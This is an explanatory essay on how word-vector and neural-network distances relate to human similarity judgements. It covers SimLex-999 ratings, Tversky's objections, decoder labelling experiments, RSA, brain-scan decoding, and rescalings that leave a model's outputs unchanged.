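|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow, cattle | 9.52 | 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| horse, colt | 7.07 | 2 | 0.65 | 2 | 0 |
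| car, horn | 2.57 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| dog, cat | 1.75 | 4 | 0.71 | 1 | 9 |
| dirty, narrow | 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Without the pair *dog* and *cat*, it would be 0.80. ρ depends only on how the pairs are ranked, so a model could get a perfect score with every cosine between 0.50 and 0.51. A perfect score would therefore show only that dissimilar words are farther apart than similar ones, not that they are far apart.

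The low rating for *dog* and *cat* is a problem for anyone who uses them as the standard example of similar concepts. The instructions explain part of it, since nobody would use *cat* to mean *dog*. But *priest* and *monk* aren't synonyms either, and they were rated 6.28. Perhaps people thought of cats and dogs as opposites, like *night* and *day*, which were rated 1.88. *Dog* and *cat* were still rated well above *dirty* and *narrow*, one of the random pairs.

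The static vectors that Hill and colleagues tested scored between 0.098 and 0.414 on SimLex-999, where the average agreement between two human raters was 0.67. On WordSim-353, one model had reached 0.713, above the raters' 0.61. This comparison favours the model, because its score is a correlation with the average of all raters, which is less noisy than any single person's ratings. A fairer comparison is with one rater's correlation with the average of the others, which is 0.756 for WordSim-353 and 0.78 for SimLex-999.

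### Leash or wolf

Every model that Hill and colleagues compared on the 333 most strongly associated pairs in SimLex-999 did worse on those pairs than on the full set. Lists of nearest neighbours suggest why. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) cites a list of the words nearest to *dog* in latent semantic analysis: *barked*, *dogs*, *wagging*, *collie*, *leash*, *barking*, *lassie*, *kennel* and *wag*. A leash is closely associated with dogs, but a wolf is much more similar to one. In CBOW vectors trained on 630 billion words, the nearest nine were mostly words for dogs or similar animals: *dogs*, *puppy*, *pup*, *canine*, *pet*, *doggie*, *beagle*, *dachshund* and *cat*, the last with a cosine of 0.71.

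One possible reason for the difference is how much text counts as context. LSA treats a whole document as context, and a document that mentions dogs may well mention leashes. In the sentences "the dog pulled hard on its new leash" and "the wolf pulled hard on the carcass", a window of two words on either side gives *dog* and *wolf* the same context words, *the*, *pulled* and *hard*. The context words of *leash* are *its* and *new*, so it shares none with *dog*. With a window of ten, *dog* shares six context words with *leash* and four with *wolf*. Widening the window shifts similarity from words that can fill the same place in a sentence towards words from the same topic.

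The experiments only weakly support this. When Hill and colleagues cut skip-gram's window from ten words to two, its SimLex score hardly improved, and their version of LSA did slightly better with the wider window. Narrow windows helped with adjectives and verbs but not clearly with nouns. Vectors trained on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, did better than vectors trained on ordinary windows over the same text. The corpus also matters. Lake and Murphy mention that CBOW vectors trained on film subtitles gave neighbours for *elephant* that were as mixed as LSA's for *dog*.

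Grammar does not help separate antonyms, because they fill the same places in a sentence. Almost anything that can be said about hot water can also be said about cold water, so the distributional hypothesis predicts that the vectors for *hot* and *cold* will be close. Whether this is an error depends on the instructions given to human raters. SimLex-999 gives low similarity scores to *smart* and *dumb* (0.60) and to *leave* and *enter* (1.38), but raters following the WordSim instructions would have counted both pairs as similar. Kliegr and Zamazal (2018), in *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, offer a third set of ratings, for which people judged whether the words in each WordSim pair are interchangeable. The accompanying paper is titled *Antonyms are similar*, and no single set of word vectors can match both that view and the SimLex-999 ratings.

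### One vector for several senses

The ratings also assume that each word has one meaning to compare, whereas a static vector mixes a word's senses. If 70% of the occurrences of *bank* are about money and the rest about rivers, the probability of each context word $c$ is a weighted average:

$$p(c\mid bank)=0.7\,p(c\mid bank_{money})+0.3\,p(c\mid bank_{river})$$

The vector describes a word that nobody uses, one that is mostly about loans and sometimes about mud.

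Contextual vectors can separate the two meanings. Lake and Murphy compared BERT's final-layer vector for *bank* in three sentences with its vectors for other words in the frame "She sees the ...":

| Compared word | *bank* after "sees the" | *bank* after "swims toward the" | *bank* after "deposits it at the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
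| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The vector for *bank* moves closer to *shore* in a sentence about swimming and closer to *cash machine* in one about depositing. BERT's vectors for *lead* also distinguished the metal from an advantage in a game, but those of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, were closer to the advantage meaning in every sentence. Lake and Murphy add that these shifts are in the right direction but don't show that the vector represents the correct meaning in any detail.

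### Scores for language models

Vectors from language models match the ratings in SimLex-999 much better than static vectors do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B a series of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a description with the word missing. They took the vector from which the model predicts the missing word as the model's encoding of the concept. With 72 examples before the final description, the cosines between these vectors correlated with the SimLex ratings at 0.776, almost the same as the 0.78 for a single human rater. FastText, a set of static vectors, reached 0.464.

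But LLaMA was given a definition of each word, while FastText was given only the word. A definition shows which sense is meant, and it may well state what kind of thing the word refers to, which is most of what SimLex-999 tests. Xu and colleagues also tested vectors with a separate entry for each sense of a word, and these scored 0.513, so separating the senses probably accounts for only a small part of LLaMA's advantage.

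The gap was narrower on a task in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Xu and colleagues predicted each choice by finding the most similar pair and rejecting the third object. LLaMA's encodings matched the human choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the sense vectors, 43.5% for FastText and 33.3% for guessing.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested 32 language models on triplets of words and found that even small models' encodings can match human judgements as well as people match one another. The best-matching layers varied from model to model. When the researchers had the models answer questions about the triplets instead, only the largest models' answers matched human judgements as well as their encodings did.

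Results on typicality are much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect the vectors of typical members to lie near the centre of their category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares three classic sets of typicality ratings with the cosine between each word's vector and the centre of its category. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.38 for the input vectors of BERT-large and close to zero for those of RoBERTa-large, a closely related model. A word's vector can therefore be near those of related words without reflecting how typical of its category people consider it.

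### Tversky's objections

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that no distance could match human judgements of similarity. His examples show the same two problems that Chen and colleagues later found with analogies. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, although a distance is the same in both directions. His example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia had very little in common.

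Tversky proposed to compare sets of features instead. If A and B are the features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, then

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

where A − B contains the features that only $a$ has. Suppose someone knows four facts about North Korea and ten about China, and three of them are the same. With θ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and every fact counting equally, North Korea's similarity to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8. China's similarity to North Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, because the comparison now gives more weight to the many things that are true only of China.

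The triangle inequality holds for the angles between word vectors, but it is less of a problem than it looks. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.9, and so do Cuba and Russia, both angles are about 26°, so Jamaica and Russia are at most 52° apart and their cosine is at least 0.62. But if the first two cosines are 0.7, the third can be slightly below zero. *Dog* and *cat* reached only 0.71 in CBOW, so the inequality allows a wide range of similarities between real words. Tversky conceded that ratings can't easily refute the inequality, because they rank pairs but don't show how distances add up.

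The usual reply to such examples is that people weight dimensions differently from one comparison to the next. Robert Nosofsky used distances of this kind in 1986 to model how people categorise:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Suppose the dimensions are location and politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). The distance between Jamaica and Cuba is 0 if all the weight is on location, and the distance between Cuba and Russia is 0 if it is all on politics, but the distance between Jamaica and Russia is 1 under any weights that add up to 1. Distances under any one set of weights obey the triangle inequality, and people appear to violate it because they change the weights between questions. Something similar is possible with word vectors. Lake and Murphy cite work in which Grand and colleagues project them onto a chosen axis, such as size or danger.

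Fixed weights alone don't produce asymmetry, because the distance is still the same in both directions. The weights would have to depend on which country comes first, or the model would need another term. Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that judgements also depend on how crowded the space is around each of the two things, with the crowding around each weighted differently. In either case, the judgement depends on more than the distance between two fixed points.

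### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected more generally, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), that calling two things similar means very little until one adds in what respect, and that the respect depends on who is comparing them and why. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner. Similarly, the word *cat* is closer to *car* than to *dog* when words are compared by spelling.

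*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) summarises a related objection, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore applied to theories that identify meanings with positions in a space. A space gives a precise measure of similarity, but two words may be close in one space and distant in another, so someone still has to choose the space. It is also unclear how to compare meanings across spaces whose dimensions differ.

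Grindrod replies that people who build word vectors treat a word as having the same meaning in two spaces to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both, so the dimensions and the word's absolute position don't matter. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) use the same idea to answer another old objection, that if a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, any change to the language might change every meaning. No two speakers would then ever mean the same thing. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen trained small models on growing amounts of text and found that the relative distances of words used frequently and consistently were resistant to change.

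Grindrod's measure is a good way to compare spaces, but it doesn't settle which space to use. The LSA and CBOW lists for *dog* share only one word, *dogs*, so by this measure *dog* means different things in the two models. Counting neighbours can't show which model is right. The method also requires knowing which point represents *dog* in each space. That is trivial for word vectors, but a decoder for a network's encodings has to work it out.

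### What a decoder condition must specify

A condition stated in terms of "semantic similarity" must therefore specify which relation it is meant to preserve. *Night* should be near *day* if the relation is interchangeability, but far from it if the relation is similarity as the SimLex raters understood it. If the relation is relatedness, a decoder that puts *leash* next to *dog* is doing well. The condition must also specify the context and purpose of the comparison, because these determine which sense of *bank* is meant and how much weight each dimension gets. The distance used inside the network has to be chosen separately.

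Durstewitz and Buehler review evidence that people differ in what they include under a concept, and that they overestimate how far others share their understanding. People agree more on everyday concepts such as *apple* than on broad ones such as *fruit*. Averaging over raters hides these differences, so a decoder that matches the average may misdescribe how any one person thinks.

The condition must also specify how exact the match should be. Ratings can at best rank pairs of words by similarity. They can also differ depending on whether people compare North Korea to China or China to North Korea, which a symmetric distance can't reproduce. The condition would be safer if it required only comparisons in a stated respect, such as that *cat* is closer to *dog* than to *car* as a kind of thing, and left open the cases where raters disagree.

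## Why require a decoder to preserve similarity, and how far does that fix what an encoding means?

A decoder is any rule that assigns a concept to each encoding, so without further restrictions an encoding can mean anything. If a network's encodings are $n$ distinct patterns of activity and we have a list of $n$ concepts, we can pair them in $n!$ ways, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Ten patterns and ten concepts allow 3,628,800 decoders. We can also change the list, so the same ten patterns could stand for ten animals or ten musical notes, just as one program can read a string of bits as an image and another can read it as a sound.

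People avoid this problem with files by agreeing on a format. Lässig argues in *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations* that a decoder inside a brain or network wouldn't solve it, because the decoder can only turn one encoding into another, whose meaning we would still have to explain. He looks to relations instead. His example is a 5-by-5 image stored as a list of 25 numbers. The list alone doesn't determine how the numbers should be arranged. If it also records which numbers are neighbours, we can rebuild the grid, but we can't tell whether it has been rotated or mirrored, which leaves eight possible pictures. A similarity-preserving decoder uses distances between encodings in much the same way.

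### The argument for the condition

The case for requiring a decoder to preserve similarity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Word vectors that lie close together belong to words with similar meanings, and distant ones belong to words with dissimilar meanings.
2. Trained networks in general arrange their encodings in the same way.
3. The correct decoder for a network assigns to each encoding the concept that the network represents with it.
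4. Therefore, the correct decoder assigns similar concepts to close encodings and dissimilar concepts to distant ones, and we can rule out any decoder that scatters similar concepts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only as well supported as they are. The first premise is roughly true if antonyms such as *hot* and *cold* count as similar. The second generalises a long way from static vectors in shallow models, and only measurements inside other networks can support it.

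The third premise assumes that something already determines which concept an encoding represents. Each word vector is already paired with a word, and when researchers test the second premise on an image classifier, they usually label an encoding by the photograph that produced it. Neither label comes from similarity. So the argument supports using similarity as a clue when we have no labels, because the clue worked in cases where we had them, but it doesn't establish that similarity gives encodings their meaning.

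### Order, scale and offsets

The condition can be more or less strict. Let $x_i$ be an encoding, $a_i$ the concept the decoder assigns to it, $d$ the distance between encodings, and $\delta$ the dissimilarity between concepts, which might come from human ratings.

| Form | Requirement | Changes to the encodings that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | $d(x_i,x_j)<d(x_k,x_l)$ exactly when $\delta(a_i,a_j)<\delta(a_k,a_l)$ | Any change that keeps the distances in the same order |
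| Scale | $d(x_i,x_j)=c\,\delta(a_i,a_j)$ for some fixed $c>0$ | Rotating, mirroring, shifting or enlarging the whole arrangement |
| Offsets | $x_j-x_i=x_l-x_k$ whenever $a_i$ is to $a_j$ as $a_k$ is to $a_l$ | Shifting, or any linear map, including stretching a single axis |

Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of *cat* and *dog* as 1, of *dog* and *car* as 7, and of *cat* and *car* as 7.5. In the invented counts from the beginning, the corresponding distances were 1.7, 12.2 and 13.0. These are about 1.73 times the ratings, so the counts very nearly satisfy the scale form. Distances of 12.8, 12.9 and 13.0 would satisfy only the order form, because they keep the order of the ratings but put *cat* almost as far from *dog* as from *car*.

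An arrangement can satisfy the offset form and fail the other two, because stretching one axis keeps equal offsets equal but can change which points are closest. Conversely, if concepts have exact positions in a Euclidean space and a network preserves all the distances between them up to scale, it also preserves their parallelograms, because the distances between points determine the shape they form. Real encodings match these distances only roughly, so the offsets need a separate test.

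Whether a decoder preserves similarity depends on how we measure distance. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) gives the example of a picture and a brighter copy of it. Euclidean distance treats them as different, but to use a measure that ignores brightness, we must already have decided what counts as similar. We have to choose the distance before the decoder. Otherwise, we could define the distance between two patterns as the dissimilarity of the concepts our decoder assigned to them, and every decoder would preserve similarity.

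### Six labellings of three patterns

Take the encodings (8, 5, 0), (7, 6, 1) and (0, 0, 9) without their labels. The closest pair consists of the first two patterns, and the farthest pair of the first and the last. There are six ways to assign *cat*, *dog* and *car*:

| (8, 5, 0) | (7, 6, 1) | (0, 0, 9) | Closest pair | Farthest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | car | cat, dog | cat, car |
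| dog | cat | car | cat, dog | dog, car |
| cat | car | dog | cat, car | cat, dog |
| dog | car | cat | dog, car | cat, dog |
| car | cat | dog | cat, car | dog, car |
| car | dog | cat | dog, car | cat, car |

If we require only that *cat* and *dog* be the closest pair, two labellings remain, because we can swap those two labels. If we also require *cat* and *car* to be the farthest apart, only one labelling remains.

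Lässig measures ambiguity by the entropy of the possible interpretations given the representation, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions still needed to settle on one. Six equally likely labellings leave 2.58 bits, two leave 1 bit and one leaves none. *Car* is the odd one out by a wide margin, but the last bit, which separates *cat* from *dog*, is much less secure. It depends on the difference between 12.2 and 13.0, which a little noise could reverse.

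The same reasoning works for any number of concepts. Suppose that one labelling fits. Another fits equally well exactly when we can get it from the first by a permutation $\pi$ of the concepts that leaves every dissimilarity unchanged:

$$\delta(\pi(a),\pi(b))=\delta(a,b)\quad\text{for all } a, b$$

Such permutations are the symmetries of the table of dissimilarities, and there is one remaining labelling for each. This holds for both the order form and the scale form, because a permutation that keeps a finite list of dissimilarities in the same order must leave each value unchanged. The scale form can rule out a poor fit that the order form allows, but it can't distinguish between two perfect fits.

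| Concepts | Dissimilarities | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | There is only one | 2 of 2 |
| Any three | All different | 1 of 6 |
| cat, dog, car, bus | One value within a kind, a larger one across kinds | 8 of 24 |
| king, queen, man, woman | Those of a rectangle with unequal sides | 4 of 24 |
| Any $n$ | All equal | $n!$ of $n!$ |

With *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus*, we can swap the two animals, swap the two vehicles, or exchange the animals with the vehicles, and still preserve similarity. So we can tell from the distances that there are two kinds of thing, but not which kind is which.

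The attribute model's patterns for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* form a rectangle, with distances of 1.30 between the sexes, 1.66 between royal and common, and 2.11 along the diagonals. If we swap male and female throughout, every distance stays the same, so we can't tell from the distances which patterns are male. The offsets don't help either, because the step from *king* to *queen* still equals the step from *man* to *woman* after the swap. But a single known label is enough to identify the rest. Once we know which pattern is *king*, the patterns 1.30, 1.66 and 2.11 away from it must be *queen*, *man* and *woman*, respectively.

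Theories of word vectors that assume a regular structure thus predict a lot of ambiguity. In Nava and Wyart's balanced trees of 15 words, seven words have two branches below them, and swapping any such pair of branches leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. The same distances therefore fit 2⁷, or 128, labellings. Real words are less regular, and the irregularities that these theories treat as noise could distinguish one word from another.

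### Matching two similarity matrices

Neuroscientists compare sets of distances using representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers typically present each stimulus several times and average the responses. They then compute a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, most often 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The results fill a square table, which researchers can compare with a table from another brain or from an artificial network. The two systems needn't have the same number of neurons, because researchers compare only the tables.

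RSA usually starts from known labels, so that the row for *dog* in one table lines up with the row for *dog* in the other. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether the tables could supply the labels. They took GloVe vectors trained on text and made a second set of vectors from photographs, by counting which objects appeared together in about nine million images and running the GloVe algorithm on those counts. They then sampled many one-to-one mappings between the words and the objects, some nearly right and some mostly wrong. For each mapping they computed the rank correlation between the two tables, and they checked whether mappings with more correct pairs gave a better match:

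| Number of concepts | Correlation between a mapping's accuracy and its match |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

The quality of the match is almost useless as a guide with ten concepts but excellent with hundreds, because each concept then has distances to so many others that few concepts could take its place. Even with hundreds, the best match can be wrong. If texts described foxes the way photographs show rabbits, the best match would attach the word *fox* to pictures of rabbits. Mistakes within a group are also harder to detect. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as *pear* and *apple*, worsened the match by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for a swap across groups, such as *pear* and *violin*.

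Roads and Love tested whether the information needed to find the best mapping is there, but they didn't offer a way to find it, which is hard when there are 300! (300 factorial) possible mappings. Most of their image vectors also relied on labels that people or programs had given the objects in each photograph, though they did get a relatively high alignment with vectors made from pixels alone.

A good match between two tables can also hide large differences. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that learned to report two features of their input, one simple and linear, the other complicated and non-linear. The networks got both right on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variance in activity and the complicated one for only about 5%. Networks trained on both features therefore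 scored as very similar under RSA to networks trained on the simple one alone. Networks trained only on the complicated feature didn't score as particularly similar even to one another. A decoder that fits the distances well could therefore miss a distinction that the network's output depends on.

### Ten output neurons without labels

Lässig directly tested labelling by similarity. He trained small networks to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit, each with fifty incoming weights. For each network, he computed the cosine between the weights of each pair of output neurons, which gave a 10-by-10 table, and scrambled the order of the neurons.

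To recover the order, he averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons he could label. For each of ten other networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orders and kept the one whose table was closest to this average. Guessing would label 10% of the neurons correctly.

| Training | Neurons labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden neurons, here 20%, at each step of training. Lässig suggests that this forces the output neurons to rely on many hidden neurons, so the output neurons for similar digits share inputs and have similar weights. With standard training, the correct order had only a small advantage over many wrong ones. Yet both kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the similarities will identify the neurons.

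Lässig also repeated the matching with fewer output neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons, it did no better than guessing, as expected, because the single distance between them is the same in both directions. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as the number of neurons increased.

The vectors in this experiment are weights, not the patterns of activity that make up encodings. An output neuron's weights play the same role as a read-out vector in a language model. Lässig argues that weights and activity are closely linked in such simple networks, but he leaves the study of activity itself to future work.

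### Is the reference table an external decoder?

Lässig is interested in consciousness. He holds that a brain state in which someone sees a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle, so the state itself must determine what it represents. A critic could object that his method doesn't meet this requirement, because the program that compares the tables is itself a decoder applied from outside.

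He replies that a format such as JPEG is a convention somebody imposes, whereas his program finds a pattern already in the networks. The same pattern appears in networks that started from different random weights, and the matching also works between networks with different hidden layers. He also says in the earlier essay that using a decoder to test whether a representation is unambiguous doesn't mean the representation needs the decoder.

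This is a good reply to the objection that the decoder is arbitrary. No choice of program could have labelled every neuron correctly if the networks had nothing in common. But it doesn't explain where the names of the digits come from. If we swapped the labels "3" and "7" in all five reference networks, the matching would work just as well but would label every 3 as a 7. The similarities determine which neurons correspond across networks, but we know which digit a neuron stands for because the training images were labelled.

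The method also assumes that the neurons stand for digits. Lässig acknowledges this and says he measures ambiguity given the context. He reports that a learned decoder could identify from the weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. This suggests that one could infer some of the context too, but the decoder chose between only two known datasets, far fewer options than all the things a neuron could represent.

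Another difficulty applies only to consciousness. The distance between the encodings of *cat* and *dog* compares two states that a network is normally in at different times. Lässig rejects the view that an experience gets its content from its relations to experiences the person could have had but isn't having, and he looks instead for relations that are present at the time of the experience. The decoder condition avoids this problem because an outside interpreter can record as many of the network's states as they like.

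### Decoders for brain scans

Researchers have built decoders that turn brain activity into word vectors. Pereira and colleagues (2018) had people read 384 sentences while recording their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) reused these scans in *Does the brain represent words?*, which describes the method. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, learns to predict a sentence's vector from the scan. The score for each prediction is the rank of the correct sentence when all 384 are ordered by the cosine between their vectors and the predicted one.

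A decoder that outputs a vector, rather than picking from a list of labels, can identify a word or sentence that wasn't in its training data, because the predicted vector may land near it. This works only if the space puts similar meanings close together, so the similarity condition is built into the decoder's output.

Gauthier and Ivanova doubted that successful decoding reveals what the brain represents. They trained decoders for seven different targets. One target was the average of a sentence's GloVe word vectors, and the others came from networks trained for tasks such as machine translation, matching captions to images, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the decoders did better than chance except the one for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The best decoders gave the right sentence an average rank of about 100, compared with 192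 for guessing, and the top four didn't differ significantly.

Each network's vectors can be partly predicted from another's, so the scans may reflect only what the networks share. The experiment thus leaves open which of these spaces, if any, the brain uses, and it doesn't show that people translate into French or search for pictures whenever they read. It also doesn't test labelling by similarity, because the regression learns from scans paired with the right sentences.

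The opposite procedure predicts the scan from the word. Oota, Manwani and Bapi (2018) did this for 60 nouns and nine people in *fMRI Semantic Category Decoding using Linguistic Encoding of Word Embeddings*. Word2vec vectors predicted the scans significantly better than random vectors for eight of the nine people, so the geometry contains something relevant. But FastText vectors, which also come from text, did about as badly as the random ones, so I'm cautious about reading much into the comparison.

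Newer decoding studies examine how predictions are arranged relative to one another, as well as the individual predictions. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) maps brain scans from several experiments into the space of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The pattern of distances between groups of related stimuli was similar across experiments, but the mapping only partly preserved CLIP's local neighbourhoods. In *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026), representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed that the decoder's high-level representation of a scan matched the meaning of image descriptions better than the low-level signal did.

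Pohl and colleagues distinguish between the information a pattern of activity carries and how the brain uses it. Accurate decoding is evidence that the information is there, but finding out whether the brain uses it requires an intervention. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and monkeys then reported motion in that direction more often. Similarity can likewise exist without the brain using it. Mamak and Miłkowski note in *Meaning from matching* that theorists have proposed structural similarity as the foundation of neural representation, but have said too little about how the brain's mechanisms use it.

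### Codes with no similarity structure

*Binary Sparse Codes* states that a code may contain enough information to reconstruct each input precisely and still not place similar inputs near each other. One-hot vectors, which have a single 1 in a different position for each word, are an example. They are all equally far apart, so the distances between words are the same however the vectors are assigned, yet language models take in text this way.

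A system can sometimes compute with such codes without unpacking them first, as Lampinen and colleagues show with the example of homomorphic encryption. Each step of a computation on encrypted data produces a new encrypted result, and anyone with the key can decrypt it to get the result an ordinary computation would have given. *A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (2015) explains that encrypting the same message repeatedly gives different and seemingly unrelated results. Two encodings of *cat* could then be as far apart as an encoding of *cat* and one of *car*. The decoder that uses the key is correct, but it fails the order form and the scale form, and no relation has a constant offset.

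The condition is therefore not necessary for representation, or even for computing with what is represented. Encryption doesn't refute the argument's second premise, which covers only trained networks, but it does mean we need a reason to believe it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that the need for efficient computation, or the way learning proceeds, may push networks towards simpler formats. Another plausible reason, which Mikolov and colleagues gave for using word vectors, is that preserving similarity can let a network apply what it learns about *cat* to *dog*. These reasons don't guarantee a particular set of distances, because a later layer can compensate for many changes of coordinates in an earlier one.

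Whether a code preserves similarity also depends on the training task. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* analyses pairs of networks that learn to send each other messages about an input. If the receiver has to reconstruct the input, then under mild assumptions every optimal code gives the same message only to inputs that are related in meaning. If the receiver only has to pick the input out from a set of candidates, even uniformly random messages can be optimal. So before we reject a decoder for placing *cat* and *dog* far apart, we need to know that the network's training favoured keeping them together.

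## Does a network's behaviour determine the distances between its encodings?

Training changes a language model's encodings only through their effect on its output. If two sets of encodings give the same output for every text, they fit the training text equally well, even if *cat* is near *dog* in one set and near *car* in the other. Two such sets are easy to construct.

### Equal scores, different distances

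When a language model has processed a text $x$, its last layer produces a final activation $h(x)$. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a read-out vector $r(y)$. As in skip-gram, the dot product of the two is the score, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot r(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h(x)\cdot r(y'))}$$

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that these probabilities stay the same if we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and undo the change in the read-out vectors, because

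$$(Ah)\cdot\left((A^{-1})^{\top}r\right)=h\cdot r$$

We can also add the same vector to every read-out vector. This changes all the scores for a given text by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same probabilities.

Suppose the final activation is (2, 1) after a text about a cat, (2, −1) after one about a dog and (−2, 1) after one about a car. Now multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 0.1 and the first coordinate of every read-out vector by 10. With three possible next tokens, the scores are:

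| Next token | Read-out vector before | Read-out vector after | Score for cat | Score for dog | Score for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| purred | (1, 2) | (10, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| barked | (1, −2) | (10, −2) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| rusted | (−2, 0) | (−20, 0) | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Each score is the same before and after the change, but the geometry is not:

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
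|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.92 |
| cat, car | 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.92 |

Suppose a decoder must assign the labels *cat* and *dog* to the two closest activations. Before the network is changed, the decoder correctly labels the third activation *car*. After the change, it must give that label to the activation for *dog*. The similarity condition can therefore select the right decoder for one network and a wrong one for another with identical outputs. How much this matters depends on whether training ever produces the second kind of network.

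### Word2vec and the balance between two sets of vectors

The same freedom exists in word2vec. Its objective depends only on dot products between input and output vectors, so we can stretch the input vectors and shrink the output vectors to compensate without changing the objective. The PMI table fixes those dot products, but it doesn't determine how far apart words with different rows are.

The training procedure limits this freedom. Each update adds some multiple $g$ of the output vector $u$ to the input vector $v$, and the same multiple of $v$ to $u$. For small steps, the square of the first coordinate changes by about $2g\,u_1v_1$ in both vectors. The sum of the squared first coordinates over all input vectors therefore changes by about the same amount as the sum over all output vectors. In the earlier update for *cat* and *fur*, the sum fell by 0.09 for the input vector and by 0.08 for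 the three output vectors.

If all the vectors start tiny, the two sums stay nearly equal throughout training. Multiplying a coordinate by 0.1 in one set and by 10 in the other would make them very unequal. The same argument applies to products of two coordinates, and together these constraints allow only rotations and reflections, which don't affect distances. But the argument assumes plain gradient steps with one learning rate for all the numbers. The optimisers commonly used for language models adjust the rate for each weight separately, so the sums may not stay nearly equal.

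Regularisation, a penalty on large numbers, can have a similar effect. In the example with *cat*, *dog* and *car*, the squared first coordinates add up to 12 for the activations and 6 for the read-out vectors. After the change they add up to 0.12 and 600, so a penalty on the total would strongly favour the first version. The total is lowest if we multiply the first coordinate of the original activations by 0.84 and divide that of the read-out vectors by 0.84, which makes both sums about 8.5. But this works only if the penalty applies to each set separately.

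### Cosines in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show what happens otherwise. They work on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from a table $X$ of users and the items they have chosen. Their model looks for matrices $A$ and $B$ for which $XAB^{\top}$ is close to $X$, and each row of $B$ is the vector of an item. They compare two penalties:

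$$\lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda\left(\lVert XA\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The first penalty depends only on the product of $A$ and $B$, so multiplying any column of $A$ by a number and dividing the same column of $B$ by it changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, rescaling the columns this way can make the cosine between any two different items exactly 0 without changing the recommendations.

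The second penalty allows only rotations and reflections, so it makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are good measures of similarity. They also note that models trained with the first penalty had predicted held-out data better in earlier experiments, so choosing the second may reduce accuracy.

They illustrated the problem with 20,000 simulated users and 1,000 items in five groups, because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real data. With 50-dimensional vectors, three reasonable rescalings of one solution gave very different patterns of cosines. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because regularisation can differ between layers, but their derivations and experiments cover only linear models.

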